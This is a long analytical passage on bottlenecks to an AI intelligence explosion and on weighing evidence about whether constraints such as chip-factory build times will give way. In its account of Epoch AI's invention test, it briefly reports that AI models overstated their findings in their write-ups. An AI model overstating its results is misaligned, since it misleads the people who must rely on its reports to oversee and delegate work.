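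Forethought answers that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. Researchers may be good at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI makes them better at it, compute will limit progress less.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far compute and researchers' labor can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies responded by buying so much more compute that the share of spending on wages fell, which suggests compute was replacing labor. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, or a θ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling.

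They then repeated the calculation with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Each experiment became more expensive over time, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

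Neither estimate deserves much weight. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second calculation therefore compares two quantities that were assumed to move together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which conflicts with the assumed ratio. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

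Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could settle the matter by randomly varying how much labor and compute teams get and comparing their results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

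### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even without a compute ceiling, progress accelerates only if improvements in AI raise research productivity faster than new ideas become harder to find. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, an acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

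Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they think the gain per point is rising, so the past average may understate the current gain.

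The threshold can also be expressed using *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

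In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) is less confident because the model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given stock of chips can do. Both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same number of AI workers have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli puts *r* for efficiency at 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. The acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The simulations also leave out the compute that experiments use, so they do not test whether that compute would run short.

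These estimates may be too high, because they all use data from years when training compute was growing quickly, and some new algorithms only help in larger models. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought accepts that software progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve *r*. The estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 would then fall to 0.6 and 0.95, both below the threshold, and Erdil's doubts about a software-only explosion would be justified even if AI did all the research.

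Training time could by itself limit the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed one, there could be at most four generations a year, however skilled the researchers were. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much of the wait these methods can remove.

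### Why data may slow progress without stopping it

Forethought divides data shortages into three kinds. A company may need more of the sort of data it already has (*quantity*), examples of the same skills performed at a higher level (*quality*), or examples of a skill missing from its data, such as running the machines in a particular factory (*coverage*).

Forethought argues that an explosion driven by software doesn't need much more data, because better software can achieve the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Chan and colleagues note that internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, so the argument depends on software improvements reducing the amount of data needed.

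Today's models work well with transformers because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs that use them, but a method that an AI has just invented would have no such coverage in training data. An AI could therefore match human researchers on established methods but fall behind them on its own inventions, a problem Forethought calls the *paradigm tax*. A company can address this by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by developing models that learn from fewer examples, but both take effort and compute.

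The quality of training data becomes harder to improve once AI passes the best people. Companies can now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, as OpenAI reportedly did with former investment bankers who built financial models. Beyond that level there is nobody to copy, so AI would have to produce better examples by thinking longer, or practice on problems whose answers it can check.

Forethought expects these two problems to slow an explosion but not prevent it. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and about 5 months. If poor data makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

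This depends on the handicap staying about the same at every step. If the delay also grew by half each time, the three improvements would take 18 months each, and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives a reason to expect a steady handicap: every new method arrives without textbooks. That reason is weaker for quality, because good examples might become steadily harder to make as AI moves further beyond what people can check.

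Forethought is also more cautious about the stage before any explosion. It thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on programming but little that shows good research judgment. But it expects AI to learn most ordinary jobs quickly after an explosion. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Whether companies would hand over such recordings depends partly on incentives, since doing so could help train their competitors' AI.

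### Judgment: inventing a method instead of tuning one

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks judgment is already a bottleneck. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that progress gets stuck wherever models have worse judgment than people or can't check their own work well. He adds that a model may write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive.

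In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI can discover a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the AI had never seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models had to choose ideas, run the experiments and write up the results without help. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups, which matters because a company can't delegate research to an AI if it has to check the AI's reports line by line.

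The test directly measures invention from start to finish, but it covers only one invention. It also compares the models with a successful human method, and many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good. A low score therefore shows that the models could not match a good human idea, but it does not show that they are worse than a typical researcher. Models are also improving quickly, so a result from October 2026 may soon be out of date.

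*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

AI does much better when the target is a number. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimization tasks.

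*An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares shallow and deep improvements using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People developed one of the deep improvements, a new way of adjusting a model during training called Muon, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems have contributed to several recent improvements, but a series of small gains may run out sooner than one that includes new ideas like Muon.

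### What is happening inside the companies

If judgment were already a severe bottleneck, AI would not be speeding up the leading companies much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal data about models, staff and compute, and on surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

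METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen by only 15 to 20 percent without it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the doubling is uncertain, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

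AI's independent work alone would not explain a doubling. Chan and colleagues report that AI carried out 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Even if that work had taken no time and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Either AI also makes people much faster at the other 74 percent, or the doubling is an overestimate.

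METR made another measurement that month, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using OpenAI's published figures on its own models. The models' pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although the usual formulas for larger models would predict a slowdown.

| Measurement | Result | What it can show | What it can't separate or reach |
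|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's invention test | 15 and 2 percent of a human method's gain | Whether AI alone can invent a comparable method | How much AI helps people who choose the ideas |
| METR at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace | How fast a whole company is improving its models | Progress on work without clear answers |
| METR on pretraining loss | Loss falling about seven times as fast | Whether the company's actual training is improving | The shares due to AI, people, data and compute |

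The results are compatible, because a company in which people choose the ideas and AI does most of the rest could move twice as fast even though its AI would fail Epoch's test. But if people now spend a fifth of the research time on choices that AI can't make, handing everything else to AI could speed up the research at most fivefold. The seven in the table is not a sevenfold speed-up in research, because loss is a score on one kind of text (here, OpenAI's own code), and nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves research ability.

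METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this assessment as a sign that AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself. The finding is good evidence that no bottleneck is severely limiting AI research now. But if compute for experiments or human judgment becomes the limit only after AI has made everything else fast, an investigator in October 2026 would have seen little sign of it.

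### Chips, memory and electricity

The ceilings in Forethought's table assume a fixed stock of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock grows about 3.3-fold a year. In Forethought's formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. Three more years of growth at that rate would raise it from 32 to about 1,150 times today's speed, if experiments stayed the same size.

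There may not be enough electricity for that. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025, with AI accounting for three quarters of the increase. If AI used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025 and chips do 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, AI computing could grow about 26-fold by 2030, or 1.9-fold a year. Three years at this slower rate would raise the ceiling to only about 220.

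The agency blames delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would draw far more power than the local grids can now support. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's available memory capacity, and it expects the shortage to raise the average smartphone price by about 29 percent in 2026.

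These are typical waits, based mostly on projects from the first half of the 2020s.

| Input | Typical wait | Where AI could save time | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Four to five years for a new factory | Chip design and the search for defects | Building the factory and its machines |
| Memory | Two to four years for a new factory | Models that need less memory | Building the factory and its machines |
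| Large transformers for the grid | Two to four years | Design | Factory space and skilled workers |
| Grid connection | Several years in crowded regions | Engineering studies | New power lines and their permits |
| Data center building | One to two years | Planning and scheduling | Construction and local approval |

The chipmaker TSMC took about four and a half years after announcing its first advanced factory in Arizona to produce chips there in volume. A company can move much faster if the building and the chips already exist. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put a very large AI computer into operation in 122 days by using an empty factory in Memphis and bringing in gas turbines for electricity. By 2025, though, so many buyers wanted turbines that manufacturers were quoting waits of several years.

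AI can shorten the intellectual part of these waits soonest. PJM, the largest American grid operator, began working with Google in 2025 on AI tools to process connection requests. A better study of a request may show that a new power line isn't needed yet. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back for 0.25 percent of the time. AI could help data centers schedule their work that way, provided regulators and utilities changed the rules for connecting them.

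Software is the fastest way around all these shortages. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment helps a researcher as much as doubling the chips, and a company can start using it the same day. This is why Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency matters so much. How fast efficiency improves explains 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, more than all the other inputs together.

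If software doesn't improve fast enough, AI progress will depend on people outside AI research, such as those who live near proposed data centers. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Better AI could design quieter buildings that use less water, or work out what compensation the neighbors would accept, but they could still refuse.

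## What evidence should change a belief about a constraint

Neighbors' objections, slow grid connections and chip shortages can each delay a data center, and a forecaster can usually find evidence both that such a constraint will move and that it will last. The forecaster can weigh a piece of evidence by estimating how probable it would be if the constraint were movable, and how probable if it were durable. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the forecaster's belief, however striking it is.

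The ratio applies to odds. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of three quarters. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

### Three decades without movement

Suppose someone thinks a constraint is equally likely to be movable or durable, so the odds are 1 to 1. In this invented example, a movable constraint has a 50 percent chance of giving way in any decade, and a durable one has a 5 percent chance.

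Suppose a constraint is equally likely to be movable or durable, and its chance of lasting through any given decade is 50 percent if it is movable and 95 percent if it is durable. The probability that it lasts three decades is then 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5 percent, if it is movable, and 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86 percent, if it is durable. If it does last that long, the likelihood ratio is about 0.15, which lowers the probability that it is movable from 50 to about 13 percent. If a leading indicator then appears that is five times as likely for a movable constraint as for a durable one, the odds that the constraint is movable rise to about 0.73 to 1, a probability of 42 percent.

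| Evidence so far | Probability that the constraint is movable | Chance that it gives way in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| One decade without movement | 34% | 21% |
| Three decades without movement | 13% | 11% |
| Three decades, then the indicator | 42% | 24% |

In this example, one good indicator offsets the evidence from about 25 years without movement. But the result depends heavily on how quickly a movable constraint would have moved. If its chance of moving were 20 percent per decade instead of 50, three decades without movement would only lower the probability that the constraint is movable to 37 percent.

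Forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, so five news stories about the same laboratory test count as one piece of evidence.

### What a hundredfold increase in effort changes

An optimist can object that those three decades are a poor guide, because AI will soon put far more effort into the problem than people ever did. How much this matters depends on what the constraint consists of.

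Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a model for problems such as economical fusion power, where nobody knows even roughly how much work is needed. (By contrast, we could estimate fairly well what it would take to give every child a laptop.) The model assumes that people solve a problem once their total effort reaches some unknown threshold, and that each doubling of the total is equally likely to be the one that reaches it. If the threshold lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is

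log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose the total effort needed could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 times the effort spent so far, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Increasing the total a hundredfold then has a log(100)/log(10,000), or 50 percent, chance of being enough. Doubling it has a 7.5 percent chance.

If people's total effort only doubled over those three decades, we should have expected them to fail, and their failure is weak evidence about what a hundredfold increase would do. But if patients must take a drug for three years before anyone can see its effect, a hundred times as much research on the same trial would not finish it sooner. A long record is strong evidence that a fixed delay of this kind will last, because the extra research effort from AI does not affect the reason for the delay.

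The model uses total effort since work began, so a hundredfold increase in the *rate* of work takes time to have its full effect. After 50 years of steady effort, one year at a hundred times the old rate only triples the total, which gives a 12 percent chance of success. Ten years at that rate multiplies the total by 21, which gives a 33 percent chance. A hundredfold increase in the total takes almost 50 years at the faster rate.

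The upper limit of 10,000 is also a guess. Raising it to a million lowers the chance that a hundredfold increase succeeds from 50 percent to a third. Cotton-Barratt discusses a version with no upper limit, in which a hundredfold increase always has the same chance of success, no matter how long people have already tried and failed. Both versions assume that a solution exists. If there is a 20 percent chance that none does, the 50 percent chance falls to 40 percent.

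The model fits badly when part of the work is predictable. A new kind of reactor may need one insight of unknown difficulty and then a thousand days of construction, which no insight into the physics would remove. Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many separate problems, returns tend to grow with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort brings roughly the same benefit. Such a field can therefore make steady progress while any particular problem stays unsolved.

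### Six questions about a constraint

Answering six questions uncovers most of the evidence about a constraint. The multipliers in the table are illustrative guesses, and they apply to the odds that more *research* will move the constraint.

| Question | Answer | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Did past surges of knowledge move it? | Yes, it loosened each time | × 5 |
| | No, despite a hundredfold surge | ÷ 2 |
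| Does it vary between places with the same knowledge? | Yes, widely | ÷ 3 |
| Has anyone overcome it? | Yes, by learning something others could learn | × 3 |
| | No, though many have tried | ÷ 2 |
| How long is the cycle time? | Too long for the rounds needed | Close to zero |
| Who can refuse? | Several parties | Limited by the chance that all agree |
| What do leading indicators show? | A reliable one has appeared | × 5 |
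| | It is missing where we would expect it | ÷ 2 |

In the unknown-effort model, a hundredfold surge in effort fails half the time even when effort is what's missing, and nearly always when it isn't. A failed surge therefore roughly halves the odds that effort is what's missing. This update applies only if the surge was in the kind of knowledge that is scarce. For example, drug chemists' tools improved enormously while drugs became more expensive. This is good evidence that faster chemistry won't make drugs cheap, but poor evidence about whether more realistic disease models would.

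Wide variation in a constraint between places, as with New York's subways, suggests that the cause is something other than missing knowledge. This makes research less likely to help and reform more likely to. People who ask only whether a constraint "can be changed" tend to miss the difference between the two.

If people have overcome a constraint elsewhere, no law of nature makes it impossible to overcome. How much else their success shows depends on how similar the conditions were. A lack of successes suggests that a constraint is durable only if people made serious attempts to overcome it, and for fusion they arguably didn't.

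**Cycle time.** If the necessary rounds of trials would take longer than the forecast period, favorable answers to the other questions can't make up for that.

**Refusal.** If five parties must all consent, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so in time, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. What each party would lose also matters, because people with nothing at stake rarely keep refusing for long.

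**Leading indicators.** Judging an indicator requires its record for constraints that didn't move as well as for those that did, and enthusiasts tend to remember the ones that did. An indicator that appears before 60 percent of breakthroughs, but also in 12 percent of cases where nothing follows, has a likelihood ratio of 5. If it appears in 50 percent of those cases instead, the ratio is only 1.2.

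### Announcements and gains in the wrong place

Companies announce ambitious dates whether or not they will meet them. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that three large chip factories in the United States had fallen behind schedule. TSMC's Arizona factory was a year late, Intel had delayed its Ohio factory from 2025 to the end of 2026, and Samsung had delayed its Texas factory to 2025. Intel has since delayed its factory again, to 2030 or later.

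Suppose companies announce an early opening for 90 percent of the factories that do open early and for 75 percent of those that don't. An announcement is then 1.2 times as likely for a factory that opens early as for one that doesn't. Elon Musk's plan for Terafab, a huge chip complex in Texas, is a recent example. Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) quotes a veteran analyst who said it would take five to ten years to materialize. An order for machines is better evidence than a press release, because a company that orders them too early loses money.

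Large gains on a step that wasn't the bottleneck should also do little to change a belief about the constraint. In Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory, a small improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 5 percent of the budget, making them 10 percent better speeds up progress by about half a percent, though news reports usually give the 10 percent figure.

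### How forecasters fool themselves

Studying only the constraints that gave way can't show how well a feature predicts that a constraint will give way, because that also depends on how common the feature is among constraints that held. Suppose 20 of 100 constraints gave way within a decade, and in all 20 cases people could test new ideas quickly. If people could also test ideas quickly for 60 of the 80 constraints that held, learning that a constraint has this feature raises the chance that it will give way only from 20 to 25 percent. If only 8 of the 80 had it, the chance rises to 71 percent.

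Skeptics make the same mistake in the other direction. Drug development, fusion and construction are standard examples of stubborn constraints because they disappointed people. A fairer sample would come from a list made before the results were known, such as a 1990 survey of the main obstacles in each branch of engineering.

Forecasters must also choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the one they are predicting. For chip factories on new sites, *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) gives an average construction time of 682 days worldwide from 1990 to 2020, 736 days in the Americas, and 918 days in the United States after 2010. All three are reasonable starting points for a new American factory, but the shortest and longest differ by almost eight months. A vaguer class, such as "large technology projects", could support nearly any number. It helps to choose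 the class before looking at its average, and to give the range when several classes fit.

Redefining the constraint after it moves is harder to notice. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, recalls an old saying that people call whatever computers can already do "machine learning" and whatever they can't yet do "artificial intelligence". By that definition, AI never makes progress. Karpf thinks that this distinction disappeared around 2022 and that people now apply the word "AI" to everything from spam filters to systems that don't exist. This broad usage leads to the opposite error, in which a spam filter's success seems to support predictions about quite different machines.

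The remedy is to write down the measure, the threshold and the date in advance. The annual State of AI Report does this with about ten predictions a year and grades them publicly. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The graders judge their own forecasts, but readers can check each grade.

For each of five kinds of task, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives an easier task that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. If AI did all ten or none of them, the forecasts were clearly off. A forecaster could test a belief about a constraint the same way, by choosing one modest and one dramatic reduction in the time it takes to run a drug trial or build a factory.

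### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

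The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI solved one of the Prize Problems in September 2026, when OpenAI produced a Navier–Stokes result with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Todd had also expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 percent.

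Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025, and the actual score was 40.7. The median was fairly close on two other tests but 20 percentage points too low on a computer security test. So how much forecasters seem to underestimate progress depends on which group we ask and how far ahead they were predicting.

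Someone who keeps revising a forecast in the same direction has probably been too cautious from the start. A person who now gives something a 10 percent chance, but expects to say 30 percent next year, should say 30 percent now. In a conversation when both worked at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett asked Ege Erdil, whose expected dates kept getting earlier, whether he should simply "update all the way". Erdil answered that he hadn't revised them often enough to be sure of a bias.

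Erdil also thought that mathematics was the wrong thing to watch, because it is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks. He considered AI companies' revenue more informative, but he had underestimated its growth too. In 2023 he suggested that the leading companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years' time. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

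Revenue is better evidence than a test score that AI does useful work, because customers are paying for the product. But revenue is weak evidence about most constraints outside computing. For example, a drug company can spend heavily on AI for its programmers without its clinical trials getting any faster.

A forecast about such a constraint depends on when AI will greatly increase research effort and whether that effort will overcome the constraint. Todd's results are evidence only about the first. Suppose they persuade someone to raise the chance of a hundredfold increase in total effort by 2035 from 40 to 80 percent. If the constraint is a missing idea, and that much effort has a 50 percent chance of finding it, the chance of finding it this way doubles from 20 to 40 percent. If the constraint is a fixed duration, the chance stays at zero because more effort can't shorten it.

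Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This is little evidence that constraints in the wider economy are durable. Most people who expect those constraints to give way didn't expect it by 2026 either, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same observation in 2035 would be much stronger evidence.

### How long it takes to build a chip factory

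The time it takes to build a chip factory is a good constraint to try the questions on, because it matters now and there are decades of records on it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'* that Wei warned shareholders the company won't be able to meet demand for a long time. TSMC therefore has a strong reason to build faster.

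The first step is to define how build time is measured. VerWey counts from the start of construction to the start of production, which leaves out permits beforehand and the slow increase in output afterward. TSMC's Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, says a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about Terafab, and TSMC benefits if would-be rivals believe him, but the figures match the records. Reports on TSMC's first Arizona factory range from about three years to nearly five, probably because they use different start and end points.

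"Chip factories will get faster to build" is too vague to test, so consider two specific claims, using VerWey's measure:

- By 2031, new American factories will take about two years, as TSMC's do in Taiwan.
- By 2036, factories in Taiwan will take less than one year, given a hundredfold increase in research on how to build them.

*Past surges.* The number of transistors on a leading chip grew more than ten-thousandfold between 1990 and 2020, but the average time to build a chip factory in Taiwan was 610 days in the 1990s, 703 in the 2000s and 642 in the 2010s. This counts against the second claim, but less than it seems to, because knowing how to make chips is different from knowing how to build factories, and the factories became much more complicated. A large one can hold 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest. Keeping the construction time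 steady may have required a good deal of progress.

*Variation between places.* Semiconductor Digest quotes a builder's figures of about 20 months for a very large factory in Taiwan, 38 in the United States and 34 in Europe, including design and permits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes the delays in Arizona to labor problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. TSMC had experience building factories but still had to learn how to do it in Arizona. That supports the first claim, though it suggests that practice will help more than research.

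*Success elsewhere.* Taiwan already meets the standard in the first claim. Nowhere comes close to the second. Even Japan, the fastest region in VerWey's data, averaged 584 days. The data exclude expansions of existing factories, some of which may have been faster.

Cycle time limits how often builders can apply lessons from one generation of factories to the next. If each factory takes two years, they can complete at most five generations in a decade. But they can learn from many projects at once. *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that TSMC is building 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

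CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a finding that permits for large American chip factories can take 12 to 18 months. Full federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average across all kinds of projects, but a 2024 law exempted many subsidized chip factories from them. Most of this work comes before construction, so it matters more for when American factories open than for either claim. A shortage of skilled labor is a more immediate problem. In Fortune (2025), Wei recalls telling President Trump that it would make finishing the Arizona expansion in five years "very, very difficult." Suppliers could also be a problem, since AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC's forecast of the equipment it needs nearly doubled within months and that its suppliers weren't ready.

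The leading indicators favor the first claim. TrendForce cites a report that TSMC's American construction time has fallen from about three years to between one and a half and two, as the company and its suppliers learned local rules. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the later factories haven't started production yet. TrendForce (2025) also noted that TSMC had moved its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) still puts volume production there in the second half of 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that machines were due to start arriving at the second factory in the last quarter of 2026. A delay to that step would be an early warning.

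Longer-term plans show no sign of a dramatic speed-up. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes a filing for a new factory in which TSMC budgets most of the equipment for 2030 and expects production in 2031. A company that expected to build in under a year could wait longer before committing to a schedule. The plan is weak evidence about Taiwan in 2036, though, because TSMC may not want the Texas factory sooner.

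Starting from even odds, illustrative weights give these results.

| Evidence | First claim: about two years in the United States by 2031 | Second claim: under one year in Taiwan by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC already builds in about two years in Taiwan | × 3 | No change |
| Thirty years without a lasting reduction in Taiwan, and no region near one year | No change | ÷ 3 |
| Reported reductions in Arizona | × 2 | No change |
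| Shortage of skilled American workers | ÷ 2 | No change |
| Long schedule for the Texas factory | No change | ÷ 1.5 |
| Final odds | 3 to 1 | 1 to 4.5 |
| Probability | 75% | 18% |

The table combines Taiwan's record with the lack of a success elsewhere because both come largely from the same data. The results also depend on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 4 for both claims would end at 43 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second. With either set of starting odds, the first claim is far more likely, even though it requires less new knowledge.

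Chip companies could also shorten the wait by putting up an empty building before they have customers and installing the machines when orders arrive. VerWey puts the building at 20 to 40 percent of the cost of a new factory, with most of the rest going to equipment. The time from order to production would fall sharply under this approach, while the time from groundbreaking to production might rise. Anyone forecasting the supply of AI chips should therefore track both times and decide in advance which one counts.
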